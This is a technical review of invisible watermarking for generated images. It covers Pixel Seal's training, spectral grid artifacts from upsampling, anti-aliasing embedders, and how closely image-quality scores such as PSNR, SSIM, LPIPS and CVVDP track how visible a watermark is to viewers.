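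An average over many pictures can also hide a problem confined to a few. If a watermark were visible in a quarter of the pictures in one of DeepMind's 25 categories and nowhere else, the overall artifact rate would rise by only one percentage point, assuming categories of equal size.

Gowal and colleagues call such pictures corner cases, meaning content that is hard to watermark well and that standard data sets barely contain. Their examples include black-and-white images, logos with a few uniform colours, slow gradients, abstract paintings, pixel art, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images.

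Watermarks are difficult to hide in greyscale photographs, logos and slow gradients because these pictures have little texture or colour to cover a residual. In a greyscale photograph, red, green and blue are equal at every pixel, so a residual that changes the channels by different amounts adds a tint. In a logo or a slow gradient, neighbouring pixels are equal or almost equal, so there is little texture to hide a faint ripple.

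One embedder handles every picture, so making the mark fainter in the pictures where it is hardest to hide can also weaken it in others. A strict quality requirement on those pictures therefore reduces robustness overall. Very simple images also carry a security risk, because an attacker may be able to guess what the unmarked version looks like and use that to remove or forge the mark.

Gowal and colleagues suggest, as one solution, leaving some images unmarked. Basic statistics are enough to identify nearly uniform images, and exempting difficult content can considerably improve the balance between quality and robustness. However, nobody can trace the exempted images by their watermark. A reported artifact rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside the share of images that the system skips.

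### Training without a pixel loss

Human studies are too slow to run at every training step, so a developer who accepts this view still needs an automatic measure to train against. Souček and colleagues' Pixel Seal, which Meta published in December 2025, replaces the pixel loss with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones.

They gave up pixel and perceptual losses because such losses can be small while the mark is plain to see. Even after careful tuning, they write, earlier methods often left waves or blobs in flat areas. Pixel Seal trains on two objectives only. The message loss penalises errors in the 256 bits that the decoder recovers after simulated edits, and the adversarial loss comes from the discriminator $D$. The discriminator works on patches of the image and gives high scores to what it takes for originals. It learns by minimising

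$$\tfrac12\Big[\max\big(0,\,1-D(x)\big)+\max\big(0,\,1+D(x_w)\big)\Big]$$

which pushes its score above 1 for originals and below −1 for marked images. The embedder meanwhile learns to raise $D(x_w)$, so that its output passes for an original. The two networks train together, and as the discriminator learns to recognise an artifact, the embedder has to remove it. In the combined loss the message has a weight of 1 and the discriminator's score a weight of 0.1.

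Developers can make the discriminator's job easier by amplifying the residual before it sees the image:

$$\hat x_w = x+\beta\,(x_w-x)$$

With $\beta=2.5$, the discriminator receives a residual 2.5 times as strong as the real one, which lowers PSNR by 8 dB. Training the embedder to hide this amplified mark makes the actual mark fainter. A $\beta$ below 1 allows stronger, more robust marks. The scaling happens only during training, and Meta's released model uses $\beta=1$, which means no amplification.

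A discriminator checks whether an image looks natural. It does not check whether the image still looks like the original, so Pixel Seal limits the residual separately:

$$x_w=x+\alpha\cdot\big(w\odot\mathrm{JND}(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The JND map, which weakens the mark in smooth areas, is a fixed formula with no learned parameters. Since $w$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than $\alpha$ times the map's value there, even though Pixel Seal has no pixel loss.

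The map follows the approach of *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), the paper that introduced WAM. On the 8-bit scale, the formula there is

$$H=L+M-\gamma\min(L,M),\qquad M=\frac{16\,C^{2.4}}{C^2+26^2}$$

$L$ depends on the average brightness around the pixel and is 3 for mid-grey, 6 for white and 20 for black. $C$ measures how steeply brightness changes at the pixel, and $\gamma$ controls how much the two effects overlap. In a flat mid-grey area, $C$ is zero and $H$ is 3. At an edge where brightness jumps by 10 levels, $C$ is 40 and, with the usual $\gamma$ of 0.3, $H$ is about 51.

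Most people would notice a change of 51 levels, so the map cannot be a literal threshold of visibility. It sets the relative size of the changes in different areas, and $\alpha$ scales them all. With Pixel Seal's final $\alpha$ of 0.2, these values would permit a change of up to 10 levels at the edge but only 0.6 of a level in the flat area. Rounding to whole numbers turns the 0.6 into either 1 or 0, which helps to explain why nearly uniform pictures hold a watermark badly.

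The map depends only on the original picture, not on the watermark pattern. WAM's developers suggest this may be why they found that their mark could still be visible at a fairly high PSNR, with regular, repeating patterns in large bright or textured areas such as animal fur.

Training has three stages. In the first, the networks train on the message loss alone with $\alpha$ at 1.0, which gives a robust and highly visible mark. The second stage adds the discriminator and gradually lowers $\alpha$ to 0.2, and the third continues training at that value. When Souček and colleagues started with $\alpha$ at 0.2, or with the discriminator on from the beginning, the decoder never did better than guessing.

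In high-resolution images, enlarging the embedder's pattern can spread artifacts from an edge into the smooth area beside it. Pixel Seal therefore computes the just-noticeable-difference (JND) map at the image's full size and applies it after enlarging the pattern. The discriminator also evaluates the full-size image during training.

### What each part of Pixel Seal contributes

Souček and colleagues measured visibility with a JND score. Unlike the JND map, which sets how much each pixel can change, the score predicts how noticeable the whole difference between the marked image and the original is. At a score of 1, 75% of observers would notice the difference. The paper defines only that point on the scale, so a score of 0.44 does not convert directly into a share of observers.

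The score comes from a model fitted to Meta's internal user studies, so it predicts what viewers would say and is a proxy by DeepMind's standard. Because it compares the marked image with the original, it is closer to DeepMind's side-by-side test than to its test with outside raters.

Besides using the score to compare nine methods, Souček and colleagues retrained Pixel Seal with one part removed or altered at a time and tested each version on 100 photographs. The last column shows the share of message bits that the decoder recovered after a combination of cropping, JPEG compression and a brightness change:

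| Version | PSNR | JND score | Bit accuracy after combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, β = 1 | 47.0 dB | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Small pixel loss added | 47.1 dB | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| No discriminator | 44.9 dB | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| No JND map | 43.1 dB | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| β = 0.5 | 46.2 dB | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| β = 2.5 | 50.1 dB | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Training at 256 by 256 only | 46.8 dB | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Removing the discriminator more than doubles the JND score, and removing the JND map triples it, so the map seems to matter more. This fits the findings of *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), which compared a discriminator loss, an LPIPS loss and a JND map at similar PSNR and SSIM. The map was the most effective at reducing visible artifacts without making the mark harder to read.

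The Pixel Seal experiments, however, did not hold PSNR constant. Without the map, the residual is about 57% stronger than the full model's, and without the discriminator it is about 27% stronger. Some of the extra visibility must therefore come from greater strength rather than from the residual's placement. All seven versions rank in the same order by PSNR and by JND score. The results show that the map and the discriminator both make the mark less visible, but not how much of the gain would have come from simply reducing the residual's strength.

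The experiments also do not show that dropping the pixel loss makes the mark harder to see. The version with a small pixel loss scored slightly better than the one without it, 0.41 against 0.44, though its bit accuracy was three points lower. The experiments do support the warning that a badly weighted pixel loss can make training collapse, since the model learned no watermark at ten times that weight.

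Raising $\beta$ to 2.5 lowers the JND score to 0.30 and cuts bit accuracy after combined edits from 0.94 to 0.86. In a 256-bit message, that means about 36 wrong bits instead of 15. The extra errors hardly matter for detecting whether a known message is present, because a random message would match that well less than once in $10^{30}$ tries. Recovering an unknown message exactly is harder, since error correction would have to repair all 36 wrong bits.

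High-resolution training barely changed the JND score (0.44 against 0.45), although Souček and colleagues list fewer visible artifacts among its benefits. It made the watermark much more robust, raising bit accuracy after combined edits from 0.68 to 0.94.

Viewers take no part in the training itself. The discriminator is a program that looks for any regularity separating marked images from unmarked ones. It contains no model of the human eye, so it can penalise traces that viewers would not see and miss others that they would. Pixel Seal therefore partly follows the stricter view that a watermark should leave nothing for software to find. It does not follow that view fully because Souček and colleagues deliberately chose a discriminator of moderate strength. They found that a more effective one removes more artifacts but leaves a watermark that survives fewer edits.

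## The view that a watermark must also leave no trace in the spectrum

A watermark can look clean to viewers and still leave a regular pattern in the image's spectrum. In *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the developers of LPIPS) argue that such a watermark is not really invisible. They say it should be hard to notice in the frequencies as well as in the pixels, because an attacker who finds the trace may remove the watermark or claim ownership of it. They describe themselves as the first to require this of watermarks for generative models. Their work appeared at an ACM conference in June 2024 as *Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts for Generative Model Watermarking by Anti-Aliasing*.

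Some owners of networks that turn one picture into another want to prove where a picture came from. In one post-hoc watermarking method, an embedder hides an image, such as the Lena test picture, in each picture after the network has produced it. An extractor can then recover the hidden image.

Zhang and colleagues tested three earlier methods of this kind on Danbooru2019, a collection of anime illustrations. The marked pictures looked much like the unmarked ones, apart from small flaws such as a few green dots. The researchers then applied the cosine transform to every test picture, averaged the coefficients and drew the result as a heat map, with low frequencies at the top left and high frequencies at the bottom right. The technique comes from *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to pictures from generative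 adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator.

Zhang and colleagues call the original illustrations natural, meaning that no network produced them. The heat map for these illustrations fades smoothly from low to high frequencies. All three watermarking methods left a clear grid artifact, and the generator's unmarked outputs had a weaker one.

### How upsampling creates the grid

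Zhang and colleagues attribute the grid to the embedder's upsampling layers and to the watermark perturbation itself.

An embedder typically shrinks the image in steps and then enlarges it again, often doubling its size each time. One common way to double the size, the transposed convolution, puts a zero between neighbouring values and then runs a learned filter over the result. Inserting the zeros copies the spectrum. Take a single row of $N$ values $a_j$, with the Fourier transform

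$$A(k)=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}a_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/N}$$

After zero insertion the row has $2N$ positions, and $a_j$ sits at position $2j$. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new transform is

$$A_{\text{up}}(k)=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}a_j\,e^{-2\pi i(2j)k/(2N)}=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}a_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/N},\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1$$

This is the old formula, except that $k$ now takes twice as many values. Raising $k$ by $N$ multiplies each term by $e^{-2\pi ij}$, which equals 1, so $A_{\text{up}}(k+N)=A_{\text{up}}(k)$. The longer row's spectrum therefore consists of two copies of the old one, a result that *Explicit Use of Fourier Spectrum in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) also derives. An image doubles in both directions, so its spectrum consists of four copies.

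The largest coefficient is usually the one at $k=0$, the sum of all the values. Its copy appears at $k=N$, the frequency of stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. Each further doubling halves the spacing between copies. After three doublings with no filtering, there are peaks at every multiple of one eighth of a cycle per pixel, horizontally and vertically. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) proves in general that upsampling repeats the zero-frequency value at regular intervals.

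The learned filter that follows could remove the copies, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, added a loss that pushed a small network towards a correct spectrum. Neither one nor three layers of 3 by 3 filters could remove the distortion, but three layers of 5 by 5 filters greatly reduced it.

### Whether the perturbation itself is high-frequency

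Zhang and colleagues argue for the other cause mostly by analogy. Pasting a small patch into an image makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and abrupt changes between pixels add high frequencies to the spectrum. They expect an embedded watermark to have a similar effect, and cite earlier work in which data-hiding networks encoded the data in high frequencies.

In one experiment, they set the highest frequencies of each marked picture to zero, keeping only the lowest 196 of 256 coefficients in each direction, and then tried to read the watermark. For paint transfer with a black-and-white logo as the watermark, the three earlier methods' share of wrong bits rose from under 0.4% to between 42% and 57%, about what guessing gives. With their own method, it rose from zero to 0.02%.

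The earlier watermarks apparently depended on the top quarter of the frequency range. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their own extractor on shrunken and JPEG-compressed pictures, which have lost much of their fine detail, so its training resembled this test. An extractor without such training might fail on smoothed pictures whichever frequencies carried the watermark.

A perturbation does not have to be high-frequency. Pixel Seal's enlarged pattern has little fine detail on a large image, and Abud and colleagues' plots of average spectrum differences also support this. They found almost no visible pattern for WAM and MaskWM, another neural method. Other methods left distinctive shapes. DCT CAISS, a classical method that spreads its signal over many cosine coefficients, left an X across the middle frequencies, and DWSF, a neural method, left a square frame. By contrast, *AWPD* (2026),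 which describes a presence detector (a classifier that looks for watermarks without their decoders), calls dense high-frequency anomalies the common feature of modern invisible watermarks.

### Blurring inside the embedder

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the layers that resize the image. Their embedder halves the image eight times and then doubles it eight times.

Keeping only every second pixel can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. A wave with 0.4 cycles per pixel has 0.8 cycles per pixel after the halving, which on a pixel grid is indistinguishable from 0.2. The usual protection is to blur first. Each halving layer applies a learned convolution and then a fixed blur with the weights (1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1) in each direction, keeping every second value.

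The strength of a blur at each frequency is its gain, the factor by which it multiplies a wave of that frequency. Write $\omega$ for $2\pi$ times the number of cycles per pixel, so that the finest stripes have $\omega=\pi$. The weights are the binomial coefficients for a fifth power, and they add up to 32. Dividing by 32 to preserve brightness gives

$$H(\omega)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{n=0}^{5}\binom{5}{n}e^{-i\omega n}=\left(\frac{1+e^{-i\omega}}{2}\right)^5$$

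Since $|1+e^{-i\omega}|=2\cos(\omega/2)$, the gain is

$$|H(\omega)|=\cos^5(\omega/2)$$

The blur's gain is $\cos^5(\pi/4)$, about 0.18, at half the maximum frequency and 0 at the maximum. Halving an image folds everything above half the maximum back into lower frequencies, and the blur cuts the energy of those waves to about 3% or less. It also weakens detail that the smaller image could have kept, with a gain of only 0.67 at a quarter of the maximum frequency.

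For most of the doubling layers, they chose nearest-neighbour upsampling followed by a convolution, because they worried that too many blurs would make the picture overly smooth. Nearest-neighbour upsampling writes each value twice, which is the same as inserting zeros and applying the filter (1, 1), whose gain has the shape $\cos(\omega/2)$. This filter completely removes the peak at the maximum frequency, but a wave at half that frequency keeps 71% of its strength.

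Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary upsampling layer did not suppress the grid well at the output, so they used a transposed convolution followed by the fixed blur there. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) also attributes errors at the highest frequencies to the last upsampling step. The final blur removes any peak at the maximum frequency. A peak at one eighth of a cycle per pixel, left by an earlier doubling, would keep about two thirds of its strength, so such peaks have to be suppressed mostly in the earlier layers.

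The final blur applies to the whole marked picture, not only to the watermark. Its gain is below 1% at three quarters of the maximum frequency, so the marked picture loses fine detail unless the transposed convolution just before the blur boosts that detail by a matching factor.

### Results of the redesigned embedder

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on paint transfer and style transfer at 256 by 256 pixels, using four different hidden images. The marked pictures had a PSNR of about 35 dB and an SSIM of about 0.99 for paint transfer, and a PSNR of 41 to 42 dB and an SSIM above 0.99 for style transfer. The extractor recovered the hidden image every time from unedited pictures.

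A PSNR of 35 dB is an RMS error of about 4.5 grey levels, more than twice the error at 42 dB. Some of this error may come from lost detail rather than from the watermark, but the paper does not separate the two. It also does not give the PSNR of the three earlier methods, so it is unclear how much pixel error the cleaner spectrum adds.

The heat maps of the marked pictures resembled those of the original illustrations and showed no visible grid. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the watermark is invisible in the frequency domain, and they enter this as "Yes" in their comparison with earlier methods. They judged this by eye and ran no classifier to test whether software could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

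Frank and colleagues had already found that a cleaner heat map can hide a usable trace. They trained three versions of StyleGAN, a GAN, on bedroom photographs, with a different upsampling method in each. The binomial version used the blur (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), a slightly weaker relative of Zhang and colleagues' kernel. They then trained a simple linear classifier to separate each version's pictures from real photographs:

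| Upsampling in the generator | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy from cosine coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Bilinear | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Binomial | 52.6% | 84.2% |

The binomial version's heat map had fewer visible artifacts than the bilinear version's, but the classifier did almost as well on it. When Frank and colleagues mapped a classifier's weights back to frequencies, a grid appeared there too. A small neural network separated all three versions from real photographs perfectly. These classifiers detected generated pictures, not watermarks, but Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion on the same kind of heat map.

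A classifier can add up many differences that are each too small to see. Suppose a watermark shifts 1,000 of the 65,536 coefficients by a tenth of their normal variation between pictures. Few people would notice this shift in a heat map, but if the coefficients vary independently, a classifier that combines all 1,000 would be right about 94% of the time.

### A watermark without an embedding network

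The redesigned embedder is still a convolutional network with upsampling layers. Zhang's master's thesis at Shanghai University (2024) describes the next step, a method with no embedding network, as a way to avoid artifacts caused by the network's structure. *High-Frequency Artifacts-Resistant Image Watermarking Applicable to Image Processing Models* (2024), published in *Applied Sciences*, describes one such method.

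The method trains a network to produce a perturbation of 128 by 128 values per colour channel from the watermark alone. It adds this perturbation to the central, low-frequency part of the picture's Fourier transform, below half the maximum frequency in each direction, and then inverts the transform. In tests on paint transfer and on removing rain from photographs, the marked pictures scored above 50 dB PSNR.

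That score is hard to compare with the scores of methods that carry 100 or 256 bits, because each trained system has one fixed watermark, which the extractor can memorise. When the developers left out the loss term for unmarked pictures, the extractor produced the watermark from those too. A marked picture may therefore need to carry little more than the one bit that shows it is marked.

The developers also replaced judgment by eye with a number, the LPIPS distance between the heat maps of the marked pictures and those of the natural ones. By this score their method beat the two earlier ones by 24.9% and 7.2% on average. But LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to people, so it has much the same weakness as the visual check it replaces. They ran no classifier either.

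A heat map also cannot show that a pattern repeats from picture to picture. The perturbation depends only on the watermark, so it is the same in every marked picture. A heat map hides this repetition because it averages the strengths of the coefficients and discards their signs. Averaging the pictures pixel by pixel would preserve it. At 50 dB the perturbation is about 0.8 grey levels. If the pictures vary by about 50 levels at each pixel and otherwise have nothing in common, averaging about 4,000 of them reduces the picture content to about 0.8 levels too.

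### Natural images or unmarked outputs as the reference

Whether a spectrum looks clean depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues compare marked pictures with natural ones, but the generator's unmarked outputs already had a grid. If the marked pictures really have no grid, the embedder has removed the generator's grid as well as adding none of its own. Anyone with both marked and unmarked outputs could then identify the marked ones by the missing grid.

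The training objective and the evaluation use different references. The pixel, feature and discriminator losses all compare the marked picture with the unmarked output, which includes the grid, so training penalises the embedder for removing the grid. The heat-map evaluation counts that removal as an improvement.

The *Applied Sciences* paper has a similar mismatch, because it measures PSNR against the unmarked output but the spectrum against natural pictures. Its method adds nothing above half the maximum frequency, so the unmarked output's grid in that range should survive almost unchanged in the marked picture. Yet the paper reports heat maps that closely match those of natural pictures and have no artifacts. Rounding to whole grey levels might hide a very faint grid, but it doesn't obviously explain why a grid visible in the unmarked outputs would disappear. If the grid does survive,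 the design is better suited to a comparison with unmarked outputs than with natural pictures.

The right reference spectrum depends on which images an observer can obtain. Anyone can produce thousands of unmarked outputs from an open generator, so the watermark should leave their spectrum unchanged. When the generator is private and its owner marks every picture, outsiders have no unmarked outputs and have to compare with other pictures. Unmarked outputs are still the safer reference for hiding the watermark, because a mark that preserves their spectrum adds nothing for either observer to find. Matching natural images serves a different purpose, hiding that a network made the picture.

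An embedder that removes the upsampling grid from an image's spectrum can work against the purpose of marking generated images. *S^2F-Net* (2026) describes a detector that treats these grids as an important cue for telling generated images from real ones. Without the grid, less evidence of the image's origin would remain if somebody later erased the watermark.

The spectra of unmarked outputs and natural images may be closer together for diffusion models than for the networks that Zhang and colleagues used. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* reports that diffusion outputs preserve the spectral properties of their training data. Where that holds, a watermarked image whose spectrum matches one reference will nearly match the other.

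A blur can also remove too much high-frequency content. In Durall and colleagues' experiments, transposed convolutions added too much of it, while interpolation followed by a convolution left too little, and either error distinguishes a generated picture from a natural one. Whichever reference is used, the watermarked image therefore has to match the expected spectrum, which minimising high frequencies does not achieve.

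### Spectral differences as a training loss

Developers can also write the spectral requirement into training, but this also requires choosing a reference. Durall and colleagues' loss adds up the energy at each distance from zero frequency and compares the result with its reference, the average for real images. Frank and colleagues tried to train a GAN with a cosine-transform penalty, and separately with a second discriminator that received only cosine coefficients. Neither worked, because the addition was either too weak to matter or strong enough to make training collapse.

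The focal frequency loss compares each output with its own target. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Focal Frequency Loss for Image Reconstruction and Synthesis*, developed it because networks tend to learn low frequencies first and neglect the ones they find hard. In watermarking, the target is the unmarked image, and the difference between the two spectra is the transform $R$ of the residual. For an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels, the loss is

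$$\mathrm{FFL}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}w(u,v)\,|R(u,v)|^2,\qquad w(u,v)=\frac{|R(u,v)|}{\max|R|}$$

Jiang and colleagues scale the transform so that, by Parseval's identity, the loss equals the mean squared pixel error when every weight is 1. They recalculate the weights during training but treat them as constants in each step. Plain squared error pushes every coefficient of the residual to shrink at the same proportional rate. The focal loss pushes a coefficient one tenth the size of the largest to shrink at one tenth of the largest's proportional rate. Peaks therefore shrink fastest, and the residual's spectrum becomes flatter.

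Because $R$ contains complex numbers, the loss covers phase as well as strength. Jiang and colleagues found that matching only the strengths produced irregular colour patterns instead of reproducing the image. Two very different images can therefore have the same heat map.

The loss is a limited measure of spectral invisibility. It depends only on the residual, so an error of a given size counts the same at a low frequency, where the image has plenty of content to hide it, as at a high frequency, where it may stand out. The loss also doesn't favour a spread-out residual over a concentrated one. A residual with equal energy at every frequency has the same loss as a single striped wave with the same total energy, because the weight is 1 everywhere for the first and 1 on the only two coefficients the second uses.

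Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023) trained *TrustMark* with the focal frequency loss. They note that deep networks can easily spot frequency artifacts in synthesised images, and that the loss was originally used to reduce them. They used it to improve image quality instead, and they report the benefit in PSNR, a pixel measure. On 900 high-resolution photographs, the full model scored 40.2 dB with the loss and 39.5 dB without it, and its bit accuracy after simulated edits was 97.3% with the loss and 97.4% without it. Adding the loss to a stripped-down model raised PSNR from 36.3 to 38.1 dB.

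Adding any further penalty on the residual can raise PSNR, so these gains do not show that the shape of the spectrum improved. Bui and colleagues also plot the average spectrum of the residual with and without the loss, amplified 100 times, but they report no band energies or detection rates.

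## Whether image-quality scores agree with what viewers see

Developers judge most watermarks by a score, and a useful score should rank watermarks as viewers do. The most direct data for checking this come from Souček and colleagues, who compared Pixel Seal with eight other post-hoc watermarks on 1,000 images from Meta's image generator, at 1280 by 1280 pixels. They report four image-quality scores for each method, plus the JND score, which predicts how noticeable the watermark is.

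Their averages are listed from the least to the most visible watermark by JND score. CIN and MBRS are older neural methods, and TrustMark and Video Seal each appear in two versions.

| Method | JND score | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | CVVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-P | 0.19 | 49.0 dB | 0.9908 | 0.0018 | 9.94 |
| InvisMark | 0.26 | 46.6 dB | 0.9823 | 0.0020 | 9.93 |
| Pixel Seal | 0.34 | 48.9 dB | 0.9905 | 0.0013 | 9.87 |
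| Video Seal 1.0 | 0.45 | 48.7 dB | 0.9958 | 0.0012 | 9.84 |
| WAM | 0.95 | 41.4 dB | 0.9760 | 0.0344 | 9.72 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 1.07 | 53.7 dB | 0.9989 | 0.0039 | 9.85 |
| MBRS | 1.59 | 46.3 dB | 0.9928 | 0.0049 | 9.54 |
| TrustMark-Q | 1.66 | 43.3 dB | 0.9886 | 0.0022 | 9.73 |
| CIN | 1.93 | 44.3 dB | 0.9894 | 0.0274 | 9.51 |

Video Seal 0.0 has by far the best PSNR and the best SSIM, and its RMS error is only about half a grey level. Yet its JND score is just past 1, the point at which 75% of observers would notice the difference. Souček and colleagues explain that its artifacts are confined to small areas, where they are easy to see, and that averaging the error over the whole picture hides them.

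InvisMark shows the opposite pattern, with the second-worst SSIM but the second-best JND score. Its residual is faint but covers the whole picture, including flat areas, where SSIM is most sensitive. An RMS error of 1.2 grey levels, equivalent to a PSNR of 46.6 dB, lowers SSIM to about 0.976 in a perfectly flat window, even if nobody can see the error.

### Rank correlation with the JND score

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order of the methods. Rank the nine methods from best to worst on each score, take the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks, and compute

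$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

with $n=9$. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

For PSNR, the ranks of the methods in the order of the table are 2, 5, 3, 4, 9, 1, 6, 8 and 7. The JND ranks are 1 to 9. The differences are therefore 1, 3, 0, 0, 4, 5, 1, 0 and 2, ignoring signs, and their squares add up to 56:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times56}{9\times80}=0.53$$

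The same calculation for all four scores gives the middle columns below. The last column repeats it without Video Seal 0.0.

| Score | Sum of $d^2$ | Correlation, nine methods | Without Video Seal 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 120 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| PSNR | 56 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| LPIPS | 44 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| CVVDP | 14 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

CVVDP agrees most closely with the JND score here, and SSIM has no relation to it. The result for PSNR depends heavily on one method, Video Seal 0.0. Without that method, PSNR does better than LPIPS, so the table gives little reason to rank one above the other.

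With only nine methods, a score unrelated to visibility would still show a correlation of 0.7 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Only CVVDP's correlation is clearly above that level.

The JND score is also only a prediction, and Souček and colleagues don't describe the inputs of the model that produces it. If those inputs resemble the quantities that CVVDP computes, part of the agreement comes from that similarity.

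Google DeepMind's outside raters reported fewer added artifacts for Video Seal 1.0 than for InvisMark, and fewer for InvisMark than for WAM. The three methods rank in the same order on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but InvisMark ranks first on both the JND score and CVVDP. This is weak evidence because it covers only three methods on different pictures, and a random order would match the raters' one time in six. The raters also had no original to compare with, whereas the JND score predicts how people judge the difference from the original. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the JND score as the ground truth for judging other scores.

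CVVDP and the JND score disagree about how visible the watermarks are, as well as how they rank. The threshold at which 75% of observers notice a difference is 1 on the JND score and 9 on CVVDP. The lowest CVVDP in the table is 9.51, so no method reaches the threshold by that score. By the JND score, four of the nine methods are above it, and CIN is at nearly twice the threshold. A developer could use CVVDP to choose between two watermarks, but a CVVDP of 9.5 doesn't guarantee that most people will miss the mark.

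### How averaging hides a small, strong mark

PSNR fails on Video Seal 0.0 because it pools millions of pixel errors into one number. For example, an error of one grey level in every pixel and an error of ten levels in 1% of the pixels both give a PSNR of 48.1 dB.

The squaring in PSNR is one choice among many. A more general formula for pooling errors $r_i$ over $D$ values is

$$E_p=\Big(\frac1D\sum_i|r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

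where a larger exponent $p$ gives more weight to the largest errors:

| Exponent | One level everywhere | Ten levels in 1% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average error) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 (RMS error, as in PSNR) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Largest error only | 1 | 10 |

An exponent of 4 makes the concentrated error count as about three times as large, while an exponent of 1 makes it count as a tenth as large, which is the wrong direction for a mark that viewers notice in one spot.

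SSIM has a similar weakness because it averages over windows. If 1% of the windows scored 0.89 and the rest scored 1, the image would score 0.9989, the same as Video Seal 0.0.

A higher exponent only partly solves the problem because, for any $p$, $E_p$ doesn't depend on where the errors are. Errors concentrated in one patch of sky are much easier to see than the same errors scattered like light grain, so a score has to account for the spatial pattern of errors before pooling them.

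CVVDP does this with its frequency bands, and its exponent of about 2.3 makes ten times the contrast count as about 200 times the difference where masking is weak. But it scores Video Seal 0.0 slightly better than Video Seal 1.0 (9.85 against 9.84), although the JND score of version 0.0 is more than twice as high. LPIPS ranks version 0.0 sixth, as the JND score does, so CVVDP is not the best score for a small, local artifact even though it has the best overall correlation.

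Souček and colleagues list Watson models, which are perceptual models of this general kind, among the training losses that developers use. Andrew Watson designed the original in 1993 to tune JPEG compression. It divides the error in each cosine coefficient by an estimate of the smallest visible error in that coefficient, then pools the results with an exponent of about 4. Later versions use a Fourier transform instead of a cosine transform. Souček and colleagues did not compute a Watson score for the nine methods, so its agreement with their JND score is unknown.

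Researchers pool scores a second time when they average over a set of pictures. If 990 pictures score 50 dB and ten score 30 dB, the average is 49.8 dB, which looks excellent even though the ten pictures have an RMS error of eight grey levels. Kazempourradi and colleagues guard against this in their robustness measurements by reporting the worst group of images alongside the average, but their main table gives image quality only as averages.

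### Marks with equal PSNR

Images can score high on PSNR and SSIM and still contain visible artifacts. *Mask Image Watermarking*, the paper that introduced MaskWM, reports that this often happened when the model was trained with only a squared pixel error to keep the mark faint. The paper compared adding a discriminator, an LPIPS loss or a JND map, and the map performed best. At low weights, the discriminator and the LPIPS loss did not remove the artifacts. Higher weights removed them but made the decoder worse at finding and reading a watermark that covered only part of the picture.

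The researchers kept PSNR and SSIM about the same in every version, so the developers could not have used either score to tell which one looked better. The researchers judged this by inspecting example pictures themselves, so we don't know how many people would notice the difference. They acknowledge that some pictures still show artifacts with the JND map, particularly in smooth backgrounds, and that WAM has the same problem.

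Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, present VectorMark, a watermark that gives each recipient of an image a different mark so that a leaked copy can be traced. They too consider PSNR and LPIPS useful but incomplete, because neither fully captures how visible a structured artifact is, so they also show example images with the residual magnified ten times.

In their measurements on photographs, four methods have PSNRs between 36.4 and 37.0 dB, a range too narrow to matter. The LPIPS values of those four run from 0.017 for VINE, a watermark built on a pretrained diffusion model, to 0.146 for MaskWM. Across all thirteen methods, PSNR and LPIPS give fairly similar rankings, with a rank correlation that works out at 0.75. The two scores agree on large differences in strength but disagree about methods of similar strength, which are the ones a developer most needs to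 compare.

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran 25 image configurations through a wider set of scores, and their results have the same pattern. These four all have a PSNR of 39 to 40 dB:

| Configuration | PSNR | LPIPS | FLIP | CVVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal, strength 0.4 | 40.1 dB | 0.0077 | 0.051 | 9.57 |
| TrustMark-C | 40.0 dB | 0.0035 | 0.047 | 9.38 |
| WAM, strength 2 | 39.4 dB | 0.0367 | 0.071 | 9.88 |
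| DWT-DCT | 39.3 dB | 0.0212 | 0.029 | 9.95 |

Which of the four watermarks scores as least visible depends on the metric. Lower is better for LPIPS and FLIP, and higher is better for CVVDP. TrustMark-C has the best LPIPS but the worst CVVDP. WAM has the worst LPIPS and FLIP but the second-best CVVDP. DWT-DCT, a classical method that embeds the watermark in wavelet and cosine coefficients, has the best FLIP and CVVDP. Part of the difference between the scores may come from the images, since the researchers computed FLIP on 60 pictures and CVVDP on 32 of them.

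The scores agree with one another when only the strength of a single method changes. Raising Pixel Seal's strength from 0.1 to 0.4 in four steps worsens PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FLIP and CVVDP at every step. The same holds for TrustMark-P, TrustMark-Q, Video Seal and WAM. PSNR is therefore adequate for tuning the strength of one watermark, and it takes the least computation of these scores.

### Where LPIPS goes wrong

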